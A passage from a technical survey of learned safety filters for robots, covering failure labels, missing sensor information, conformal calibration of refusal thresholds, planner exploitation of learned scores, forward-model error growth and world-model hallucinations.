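A filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, so the recordings have to include failures, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can easily spill sweets 150 times, but they can't record an arm injuring a person that often. A written rule about distance or force doesn't need such recordings.

Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When the team trained the simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe when the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

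Scarce failures are harder to learn from when the labels are only yes or no. Hsu and colleagues note that a critic trained on such labels learns slowly because it learns only from actual failures, whereas a critic trained on a continuous margin also learns from near misses. Rare failures can also make a bad classifier look good. If 5% of frames show a failure, a classifier that labels every frame safe is 95% accurate.

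### Labels that judge only the present

People label what they can see in a frame, but a filter must predict whether the robot can still recover. In one recorded sequence from the block task, the safety value became negative at step 14, when the arm had pushed the red blocks hard enough that they were going to fall. The failure classifier did not flag a failure until step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. The learned value can detect an unavoidable failure before it is visible only if the world model and the reinforcement learning are both good enough, and better labels cannot make up for errors in either.

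Mootz and colleagues build recoverability into the labels instead. After a proposed action, they run the backup policy and label the action a hazard if the policy fails to recover. A classifier trained on these labels directly predicts whether the backup can recover, which is the prediction the filter needs. However, the labels hold only for that backup policy, so changing the policy requires new labels. Because each label comes from running the backup, labeling on a physical robot also means letting some failures occur.

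### Facts the sensors do not show

A classifier can't learn something that its inputs don't contain, even from perfectly labelled data. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72°C. An infrared camera can measure its temperature, but a colour camera shows only whether some of it has melted. The researchers trained one latent safety filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings. The labels for both came from the infrared images.

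The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17. It intervened, often early, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. The colour-only world model had often predicted that the wax would overheat even if the arm lifted the pan, so lifting it had little predicted benefit for the fallback policy.

Kim and colleagues propose a way to detect such a gap before anyone runs the robot. They estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes:

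(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the image X is known. Colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty, and infrared images removed 80%. Accuracy would have hidden most of the problem with colour images, because a simple classifier was right 87% of the time on them and 97% of the time on infrared images. The estimated reduction is a lower bound, so a low figure may also mean that the classifier used to compute it was too simple.

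They then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the robot. The colour images still contained little information about the temperature, and the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the one that used both cameras. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan helps, without teaching it when lifting is necessary.

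In a simulated version, a car heats up inside a hot zone but looks burnt in the colour images only after it leaves. The filter trained on colour images kept the car in the zone, where it overheated without ever looking burnt, while the filter with infrared drove it out.

In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. Colour images were enough to recognise a spill but not to predict one reliably. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the actions that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake once. Kim and colleagues then set each filter's threshold from these trials, and both filters allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless,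 the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours. The colour-only filter allowed 18%, because it needed a stricter threshold to block as many pours from a full bottle.

*Safe-Night VLA* (2026) found a similar benefit from heat sensing in a task policy. A robot with only colour cameras rejected a false target shown in a mirror in 2 of 20 trials. Adding thermal cameras raised this to 12, and also adding a filter for geometric constraints raised it to 19, so the thermal and geometric information were complementary.

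### What each method leaves to be verified

A written rule such as "temperature below 72°C" can't run without a temperature reading, so a missing sensor is hard to overlook. A trained classifier returns a score whether or not the image contains the relevant information. Kim and colleagues call such gaps unknown unknowns, because the latent representation may have no variable for the missing quantity, and the robot then can't track its uncertainty about that quantity.

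To verify a set of rules, someone has to show that the limits are right, that the robot estimates each quantity accurately enough, and that the rules cover every failure that matters. Covering every failure is difficult in a kitchen, where the list might include spills, broken cups and scorched wax. A trained classifier can cover any failure that people can recognise in the recordings, but to verify it, someone has to check that the labels match what people mean by failure and measure its errors on new data from the whole operating domain, including bags that behave differently. The learned safety value has to be checked separately. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value may all be wrong.

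Changing the limit is also easier with a rule. If the wax must now stay below 65°C, an engineer edits one number, whereas a trained classifier needs new labels and retraining. In both cases, a filter that relies on a safety value must recompute that value.

Engineers can combine the two methods. In the wax experiment, a rule applied to the infrared images labelled the data for a classifier that received only colour images. This makes the classifier easier to test, because engineers can keep the infrared camera running during trials and count how often the classifier's output differs from the rule's. No such instrument exists for the bag of sweets, so a person has to check the classifier's output by looking at the table.

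## Setting the threshold: false acceptances and false refusals

A trained classifier returns a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the filter starts refusing actions. A false acceptance is an unsafe action that the filter lets through, and a false refusal is a safe action that it blocks. A stricter threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false refusals more common.

In the cart's first cycle, the distance sensor reads 1.3 m to the wall. At that distance, holding speed leaves 10 cm to spare. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 15 cm. A filter that requires no spare distance accepts holding speed, which is a false acceptance if the wall is actually 1.15 m away. A filter that requires 15 cm to spare refuses it, which is a false refusal if the wall is 1.3 m away. No threshold avoids both errors, because the sensor reads 1.3 m in both cases.

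The false acceptance rate is the share of unsafe actions that the filter allows, and the false refusal rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks. An engineer needs to know both, because a filter that blocks everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold τ so that the false acceptance rate stays below a chosen level δ. The score measures danger, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above τ. The engineer collects n unsafe actions that were not used in training and scores each one. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

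Mootz and colleagues calibrated with 598 unsafe actions and a tolerated rate of 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, k is 11, and the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

The bound follows from counting ranks. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the 598 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 ranks in the combined set. The filter accepts the action only if its score is among the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or about 1.8%.

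The bound on false acceptances holds even if the classifier is poor. A classifier that returned random numbers would satisfy it, but the filter would refuse about 98% of safe actions along with about 98% of unsafe ones. Calibration fixes the false acceptance rate, and at that rate a better classifier refuses fewer safe actions.

Kim and colleagues set their rice-pouring thresholds this way. They tolerated a false-acceptance rate of 12% on 50 spills, so they set each filter's threshold at the sixth smallest probability it predicted for those spills. The threshold was 24% for the filter with a touch sensor and only 2% for the colour-only filter, which explains the latter's many false refusals. Each filter let 14% of full bottles pour, which is consistent with the 12% target in a sample of 50.

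### What the bound promises and what it requires

The 2% is an average over new unsafe actions and over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. If the scores are independent and no two are equal, about 35% of calibration sets of 598 would give a threshold whose true false acceptance rate is above 2%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, in which the error stays below the chosen level with high probability over the calibration data. In the maze, taking the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th would keep the true rate below 2% with about 95% confidence, but would cause more false refusals. Anyone certifying one particular robot would want the stronger guarantee, because that robot has only one threshold.

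The false acceptance rate is also measured per unsafe action proposed, and a bound on it doesn't limit how many unsafe actions the planner proposes. If a planner proposes 50 an hour, a filter with a 2% false acceptance rate lets through one an hour on average.

One condition is that the new unsafe actions must be exchangeable with the calibration ones, which means that shuffling old and new together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. Two hazards from the same episode are not independent, so Mootz and colleagues used only one hazard from each episode.

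The other condition is that the classifier must be final before anyone looks at the calibration data. If an engineer trains it further on the calibration hazards, it will give them higher scores than it gives to new hazards. The threshold then rises, and more new hazards score below it. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reuses such data to improve a safety classifier, so it develops a more conservative test to keep its statistics valid.

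The bound also depends on what people labelled as unsafe. *AnySafe* (2025) calibrated one filter on three datasets that differed only in how close an approach had to be to count as a failure, and the size of the unsafe set the filter enforced was different for each dataset.

### Three encoders in a maze

Two filters with the same false acceptance rate can differ greatly in how many safe actions they refuse. Mootz and colleagues studied how much of this difference comes from the latent. They used a simulated U-shaped maze where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. In each episode, one extra block stands in a random cell. The filter receives the ball's position and velocity directly, but the block appears only in the camera images. An action is five consecutive pushes, and the fallback is to brake. The team labelled an action a hazard if the ball hit anything before it finished braking. The data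 came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes, and about 17% of the actions were hazards.

The filters differed in where the safety labels entered the training. For the "planner latent", the team trained a world model without safety labels and left it unchanged. For the "jointly trained latent", they trained the world model to predict both the safety label and the next latent. For the "safety latent", they trained a separate encoder on the labels alone, and the planner kept using the original world model. They then trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it at 2%.

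To measure what each latent forces on a filter, they grouped similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 30 |

Cells B and C hold 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%. To avoid accepting a recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both B and C, including their 60 safe actions. It can accept every other cell, because all the recorded hazards are in those two. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting none of the recorded hazards. The same reasoning works for any number of cells.

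With 100 groups of latents and 9 groups of actions, the results were:

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The overlap is a rough guide to how a real filter will behave. It depends on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of latents instead of 100, the safety latent's overlap fell to 37%, and if every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. The minimum also doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can score two actions in the same cell differently. The filter on the planner latent refused only 30% of safe actions, even though that latent's overlap was 96%. The jointly trained latent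 had slightly less overlap than the planner latent, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

The refusal rate depends on more than the information in the latent. A classifier given the block's true position refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one given the safety latent, although it had all the information it needed. Presumably the safety latent was easier for the small classifier to learn from. Mootz and colleagues acknowledge that their figures compare the classifiers they trained, not the best possible ones.

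The advantage of the safety latent also depends on the tolerated rate:

| Tolerated false acceptance rate | Safe actions refused, planner latent | Safe actions refused, safety latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

### A blind spot inside the average

The filter on the planner latent met its bound, accepting 1.8% of all hazards. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, more than eight times the overall rate. The overall rate can stay low if these hazards are a small minority. For example, if the block caused one hazard in ten, a filter that accepted 15.3% of those and 0.3% of the rest would accept 1.8% overall.

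To find out whether the latents recorded the block at all, the team built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, velocity and action, but the block stood in a different place, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent was right about both scenes in 10% of pairs, and the filter on the safety latent was right about both in 86%.

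The planner's encoder received images that showed the block but left the block out of its latent, since a world model can learn to predict its own next latent well without recording everything in the picture. A better classifier on the same latent could not recover the block, but a separate encoder could because it works from the images.

For safety, this matters more than the difference in refusals. A manufacturer could truthfully report a false acceptance rate below 2% for a robot that can't detect one kind of obstacle. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about limits on average cost, which a planner can satisfy while still permitting a few severe violations. An engineer could bring the false acceptance rate for block hazards down to 2% by calibrating on them alone, but would first have to suspect that blocks were a problem. The filter would also have to refuse many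 more safe actions, because it can't tell where the block is.

### The filters with a planner

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter for 150 episodes, of which 109 had a goal the ball could reach. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of these goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. With the filter on the safety latent, the planner still reached 72%, while wall contacts fell to 6% and block contacts to 1%. With a reference filter that read the block's position from the simulator, it reached 74%.

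The other two filters refused so many actions that many episodes ended with neither a goal nor a contact. Among episodes with a reachable goal, this happened in 61% with the planner latent and 68% with the jointly trained latent. The ball braked so often that it had few chances to hit anything, which also explains why a filter that couldn't detect the block allowed contact with it in only 3% of episodes.

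The comparison is not quite even, because in these runs the safety latent's filter used the classifier trained together with its encoder. In the earlier test, that classifier refused 19.4% of safe actions rather than 16.1%, so the change probably didn't improve the safety latent's results. The paper says that all of these results come from one environment and one world model, and that the 2% bound holds for the random actions in the recordings. It leaves extending the bound to actions proposed by a planner for future work.

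### When a planner searches for high scores

A planner compares many candidate actions and picks the one that scores best. If the scores contain errors, it will probably pick one whose score is too favourable.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect with learned scores for task performance, not safety. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. At each step, the planner started with an action sequence from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, generated 256 noisy versions of it, and scored each with a network trained on pairwise comparisons. It then executed an average of the versions, weighted towards the high scorers. In a "hard" search, almost all the weight went to the top scorer. The planner used the exact simulator as its forward model, so the failures came from the learned scores.

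The copied policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs without search. Hard search with the true score also succeeded every time, and did the task better. When hard search used a network trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, it opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. With a network trained on 300 human comparisons, hard search never opened the drawer, although that network agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons.

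Accuracy on held-out data had not revealed the problem, because the planner's candidates did not resemble that data. The network trained on 500 comparisons judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its ranking of the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true ranking. In one recorded run, hard search moved the arm to a part of the workspace that the training data never covered.

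Bakshi and Bose also prove how bad this can get. Suppose the planner picks the top scorer of N candidates, and σ is the spread of the scoring errors across them. Then the true improvement over an average candidate can fall short of the predicted one by as much as

σ √(N − 1)

With 256 candidates, the worst-case error is 16 times the spread of the errors. If the scores follow a bell curve, the predicted improvement from N candidates grows much more slowly than the worst-case error, roughly as √(2 log N) times the spread of the scores, so adding candidates eventually weakens the worst-case guarantee.

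A safety filter that checks only the planner's final choice is under less of this pressure, because the planner searches for actions that reach the goal, not for a low danger score. The pressure returns if the planner keeps proposing actions until one passes. Suppose all sixteen candidates in a cycle are hazardous and the filter accepts each with a probability of 2%. If its errors are independent, at least one hazardous action passes in about 28% of such cycles. If the filter always misjudges either all sixteen or none, the figure stays at 2%.

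Screening more candidates does not always increase safety violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a method, FOCAL, in which a safety critic screens up to 64 candidates and the robot executes the passing candidate with the highest expected reward. Going from 1 to 64 candidates reduced safety violations on two simulated tasks and left them at zero on three others. The critic still made many errors. On the three tasks with violations where the paper measured this, the critic had approved the action at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. These figures somewhat overstate the critic's errors, because a later mistake in the same episode also makes an earlier step count as unsafe. FOCAL draws its candidates from a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, which probably keeps them close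 to actions the critic has learned to judge.

Bakshi and Bose also found that search helped in a window-opening task at every number of labels they tried, and that it became safe on the drawer task with 2,000 comparisons. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that several kinds of planner all overestimated their results by nearly the same amount. It found no sign that adding gradient-based search to random sampling exploited the model more. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans around the best ones so far and which also drove the ball in the maze. During this search, however, the plan's predicted score kept improving while its true score stopped improving or got worse.

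### Calibrating for the planner

The 2% bound weakens as the planner's hazards differ more from the calibration hazards. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which concerns optimisation software, proves a general rule that the error bound grows by ρ if the two distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation. This means that no event's probability differs by more than ρ between them. A difference of 0.1 would turn a 2% bound into a 12% one. For a planner that searches, ρ could be much larger, and an engineer can't estimate it without data from the planner.

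The obvious remedy is to collect that data. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates by their true results and used the ranking to limit how hard the planner searched. The drawer then opened in all 50 runs with both the synthetic and the human labels, although with the human labels the method achieved this by turning the search off. When they instead spent half of a 500-comparison budget on the planner's own episodes, hard search recovered most of its lost performance. The equivalent for a safety filter is to calibrate it on hazards that the planner proposed, but on a physical robot somebody has to collect examples of those hazards without hurting anyone.

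The new threshold changes the hazards again, because a stricter filter brakes more often and so puts the robot in different states, where the planner proposes different actions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, and adds an allowance for the next one. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), the allowance is proportional to how much the policy has changed.

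Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that an engineer who compares many policies by their calibrated risk and picks the boldest that looks safe is more likely to pick one whose risk has been underestimated. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any given action. Its safety guarantee holds for finite samples, but they tested it on medical question answering and molecule design, not on robots. Other methods adjust the filter while the robot runs. The one in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) makes the filter more cautious when the world model's predictions turn out wrong.

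## How the forward model predicts, and how its errors grow

The classifier evaluates the state that the forward model predicts, so the robot can crash even if the classifier is right about every state it receives. Forward models range from two-line calculations from school mechanics to neural networks trained on hundreds of hours of video. They differ in the data they need and the parts of the world they leave out.

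### Equations of motion

The cart's forward model consists of two equations. If the cart moves at speed v and accelerates at a for a cycle of length t, it covers vt + at²/2 and ends at speed v + at. Engineers only have to measure how hard the cart can brake, and a few test stops are enough. For a robot arm, they need the length, mass and mass distribution of each link. The arm's equations of motion then give the acceleration of every joint for any set of motor torques, even for movements that nobody has tried.

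A model built from an engineer's equations is wrong wherever the engineer left out a term or gave one the wrong value. *Physical AI* (2026) lists errors in mass, inertia, friction and compliance, which is how far parts give under load. Motors add errors through delay, torque limits and backlash, the play between gear teeth. For walking robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) recommends measuring masses and inertias precisely as often the most effective first step. Even with precise measurements, the equations for a robot arm don't describe other objects, such as cups on a table.

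### Simulators

A physics simulator applies equations of motion to many bodies at once, with rules for contact between them. It can predict that a cup will tip over, but only if someone enters the cup's shape, mass and friction. Bolla's filter could simulate ahead in an exact copy of its world, but in a real kitchen an engineer would have to estimate those numbers for every object. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes this estimation as challenging. The numerical method that steps the equations forward in time adds further error.

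Simulators also simplify on purpose. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, found that simulators often simplify or omit the behaviour of real electric motors, so the same command produces a different force on the real robot. To limit computation, most simulators use simplified surface shapes and model soft materials, rolling resistance and changes in friction somewhat less accurately.

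*Physical AI* suggests that engineers look for such errors by sending the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing the responses. If the robot overshoots, slips or jams where the simulated one did not, the simulator's dynamics are probably wrong. The comparison covers only the movements the engineers replay.

### Equations with a learned correction

Another option is to keep a simple model and train a network to predict its errors. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, did this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that is 1.32 m tall, weighs about 40 kg and has 23 motorised joints. Their simple model ignores the legs altogether and treats the robot as a point with a heading:

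p(k+1) = p(k) + Δt · (u(k) + d(k))

Here p is the position and heading, Δt is the length of a time step, and u is the commanded velocity and turning rate. The residual d is the difference between the commanded motion and the actual one, so it includes everything the robot's legs do that the simple model leaves out.

To learn d, the team recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking with each of two controllers, the manufacturer's and one they had trained themselves. Their network takes the last four positions and commands and generates likely values of d, from which the filter computes an average and a spread. The filter subtracts the average from the command. For example, if the robot tends to walk 0.1 m/s slower than commanded, a request for 0.5 m/s becomes a command for 0.6 m/s. When the spread is larger, meaning the robot's response is less predictable, the filter is more cautious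 near obstacles.

In the hardware tests, the robot located obstacles with its own laser scanner and followed a planned path past them. Without a filter, it tracked the path too loosely to avoid all contact. A filter that used the simple model alone either let it hit the obstacle or was so cautious that the robot took almost twice as long to reach its goal. When the filter also used the learned correction, the robot got past without contact. It also walked outdoors among pedestrians while a person steered it with a joystick. Yang and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials they ran, so the tests show that the method can work on a real humanoid but don't give a collision rate.

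The method also bounds the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. The bound depends on how widely d can vary, and the team used the largest variation in their experimental data. The bound therefore applies to a robot that walks as it did in that data. If the robot walked on ice or carried a heavy box, d could vary more, and the bound would no longer hold. The proof also covers only one obstacle at a time.

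### World models learned from images

A world model learns from recordings of camera images and the robot's actions, and needs no equations or list of objects. It usually needs a lot of recordings. Nakamura and colleagues used 1,300 recordings for one task with a bag of sweets. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, built a dataset of 427 hours of simulated video covering 210 tasks.

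A world model leaves out what the recordings did not contain, such as the stiffer bags that Nakamura and colleagues' filter failed on. It can also leave out things they did contain, such as the extra block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. This makes its limits harder to state than those of a physics simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

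### The disturbance term

Whichever model engineers choose, its errors go into the disturbance d, the same term that covers the movements of pedestrians:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

A safety guarantee therefore holds only while the model's errors, too, stay within the set D.

Suppose the cart's filter allows for no disturbance, and a damp floor has cut the cart's braking from 2 m/s² to 1.6 m/s². The cart is 1.3 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the controller proposes to hold that speed. The filter simulates one cycle at constant speed followed by full braking, and the classifier checks each predicted state for contact. In the prediction, the cart travels 1.2 m and stops 10 cm short of the wall. The classifier correctly finds no contact in the predicted states, and the action passes. The real cart needs 0.2 m for the cycle at constant speed and 2²/(2 × 1.6) = 1.25 m to brake, a total of 1.45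 m, so it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped 5 cm short of the wall.

The model's error is hard to notice in time. While the cart holds its speed, the model doesn't use the braking figure, so its prediction for that cycle is exact. An engineer who compared predictions with reality only at constant speed would measure a disturbance of zero. Once the cart brakes, the error in the first cycle is only 2 mm in position and 0.04 m/s in speed. The filter starts each cycle from fresh sensor readings, but it first predicts a collision after three cycles of braking, about half a second before the impact, when the cart is already braking as hard as it can.

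If D had included every braking strength from 1.6 to 2 m/s², the filter would have required 1.45 m and refused to hold speed.

### How errors grow along a rollout

The 2 mm error becomes a collision because a rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted state and the real state after k steps. In the next step, the model adds a new error of at most ε. The old error may also grow, because two states that start e(k) apart can end up further apart even if the same dynamics apply to both. If one step stretches any difference by at most a factor L, then

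e(k+1) ≤ ε + L · e(k)

The prediction starts from the true state, so e(0) is zero. The error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after H steps

e(H) ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, the last formula would divide by zero, but the sum before it is simply Hε. With an error of 1 mm per step, the bound is:

| Stretch per step, L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
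|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 mm | 6.5 mm | 8.8 mm |
| 1 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 mm | 16 mm | 57 mm |
| 1.5 | 13 mm | 113 mm | 6.6 m |

If L is below 1, the dynamics pull nearby states together and the error levels off, here at 10 mm. If L is 1 or more, the error keeps growing. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this bound that also covers random predictions. They show that L can be the smaller of the model's stretch factor and the real system's, and that the bound is tight when the model is linear and deterministic.

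The distance between states has to include every state variable. If the cart has room to brake for ten cycles on the damp floor, its position error grows from 2 mm after the first cycle to 200 mm after the tenth. Ten errors of 2 mm would account for only 20 mm of that. The rest comes from the speed error, which grows by 0.04 m/s each cycle and adds to the position error. If a metre and a metre per second count equally, ε is about 0.04 and L about 1.05, so the bound after ten cycles is 0.51, compared with an actual error of 0.45.

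In practice, the theorem's weak point is its assumption that the one-step error stays below ε in every state and for every action. Tests on held-out recordings usually measure only the average error over states like the recorded ones, and a planner's search can reach states unlike those, as it did in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task.

### Contact and friction

The bound is of little or no use once the robot touches things. Suppose an arm moves its hand over a cup with almost no clearance. If the hand is 1 mm lower, it catches the rim, and one step later the cup is 50 mm from where it would have been. L is then at least 50. With ε at 1 mm, the bound after three steps is at least 1 + 50 + 2,500 mm, or about 2.55 m, which is too large to help decide whether the cup falls over. If the hand and the cup were perfectly rigid, their speeds would jump on impact, no finite L would exist, and the theorem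 wouldn't apply. An engineer can still use a smaller L for movements through free space if the predicted path stays further from every object than the error bound.

Contact also makes a model harder to learn. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, simulated a 10 cm cube thrown onto ground of three stiffnesses. A cube that lands on one corner can fall either way, depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is, so two nearly identical throws can end very differently. Even the exact simulator, starting from slightly noisy measurements, predicted the motion less accurately on stiffer ground. But the neural networks' training error rose nearly twice as fast with stiffness as the simulator's error. For long predictions on the stiffest ground, the networks used data 100 times less efficiently.

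Parmar and colleagues say this is partly because neural networks tend to fit a smooth curve through their data, whereas speed changes almost instantly in an impact. *ContactNets* (2020) had illustrated the problem a year earlier with a much smaller example. A network trained on 20 noisy samples of a body hitting the ground missed the jump in speed and predicted that the body would sink well into the ground. A model with the contact equations built in had to learn only the height of the ground, and it predicted the impact better.

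Many simulators avoid the jump by making contact soft, as if every surface were a stiff spring. The stiffest ground that Parmar and colleagues tested was comparable to the default in MuJoCo, a simulator widely used in robotics. The cube sank 12 mm into it, more than a tenth of its width, whereas real hard objects deform too little to see. Contact is therefore easier for a forward model to predict in such a simulator than in the real world. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, slightly wrong values for contact stiffness, friction or the shape of the terrain can change the forces on a robot's feet enough to destabilise a walking policy that otherwise works.

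### How far ahead a filter has to predict

Short rollouts limit how far errors can grow, and Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that they are often long enough to keep a robot safe. For example, a driver avoiding a pedestrian needs to look ahead only as far as it takes the car to stop. Their main assumption is that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the robot does. They also assume a cautious model, which predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the real one. Under these assumptions, they prove that short predictions can identify safe actions, at least in states where the predicted sets are narrow enough.

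They tested the idea on four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling over, and the fourth had to run without touching the ground with its head. The method trained a policy using ten-step rollouts. It earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several methods that had no forward model, with a fraction of the safety violations. They averaged over several models' predictions because taking the worst one had proved too cautious, so the proof does not cover the version they tested. For two of the robots, they also removed contact forces from the observations because these were hard to model.

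The argument works for the cart, but the required horizon depends on the floor condition, which the model gets wrong. From 2 m/s, the cart stops in ten cycles on a dry floor and thirteen on the damp one. The assumption fails for the pendulum whose motor can hold it still only up to about 8.6 degrees. If the pendulum starts at rest at 10 degrees, it takes about 0.8 s to fall past its limit of 17 degrees, even with the motor pushing back as hard as it can. This time grows without limit as the starting angle gets closer to 8.6 degrees. In Nakamura and colleagues' block task, the learned safety value dropped below zero 14 steps before the blocks had visibly fallen, so a ten-step rollout from that point would have ended with the blocks still standing.

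*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that short rollouts remain a common remedy for error growth. But *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a rollout short enough to be accurate does not establish long-term safety, because an action can have consequences after the last predicted state. A short rollout is enough if it ends in a state where the robot can safely stay, as the cart's does. Nakamura and colleagues' filter uses a learned safety value to judge everything after the first step. Training that value still uses longer rollouts, so the world model's errors can distort it.

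### Predictions of things that cannot happen

If a forward model uses a wrong braking figure, the state it predicts is at first close to the real one. A world model can also hallucinate, meaning that it predicts a scene that looks plausible but could not occur. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that it hallucinated in three ways.

Sometimes the latent was wrong before the model predicted anything. Given a maze it had not been trained on, the model could put the robot and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data. A filter using that latent would check for collisions with the wrong walls. In other cases, the prediction barely depended on the action, so a filter would give nearly the same result for every candidate action. Longer rollouts included impossible events, such as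 a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the training data. The hallucinations were concentrated in states that were rare in the recordings. Three warning signals that need no labels tracked rollout error with a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude over 9,000 held-out sequences. One decodes the predicted latent into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the latent has changed. Another measures how much the predictions differ between random seeds.

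On ten new tasks, the model's predictions were worse than repeating the last image. The team then used one of the warning signals to choose actions that the model was likely to mispredict, and collected 50 recordings per task. After further training on these, the predictions beat the repeated image, and the score of a planner using the model rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Random actions scored 0.12. Data from experts or from people playing raised the planner's score to 0.36. These scores come from three episodes per task. More data from a task would improve almost any learned model, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as the size of the model. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings apply to real robots.

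*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect a world model's hallucinations while the model was running. The model used DINOv2 latents, like the one that predicted the bag of sweets. By step 17 of one rollout through a simulated maze, the robot's predicted position had drifted into a part of the maze that the robot never entered, yet the predicted latent looked normal. The detector learns from real transitions which states can follow the current one. At its best, it ranked a hallucinated prediction as more suspicious than a correct one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

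The detector does not take the action into account, which is a serious limitation for a safety filter. If an action will knock a cup over but the model predicts that the hand will stop just short of it, the detector may miss the error because the predicted scene is possible in itself. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested a term that compares the prediction with the action, but it added little in their two small navigation environments.

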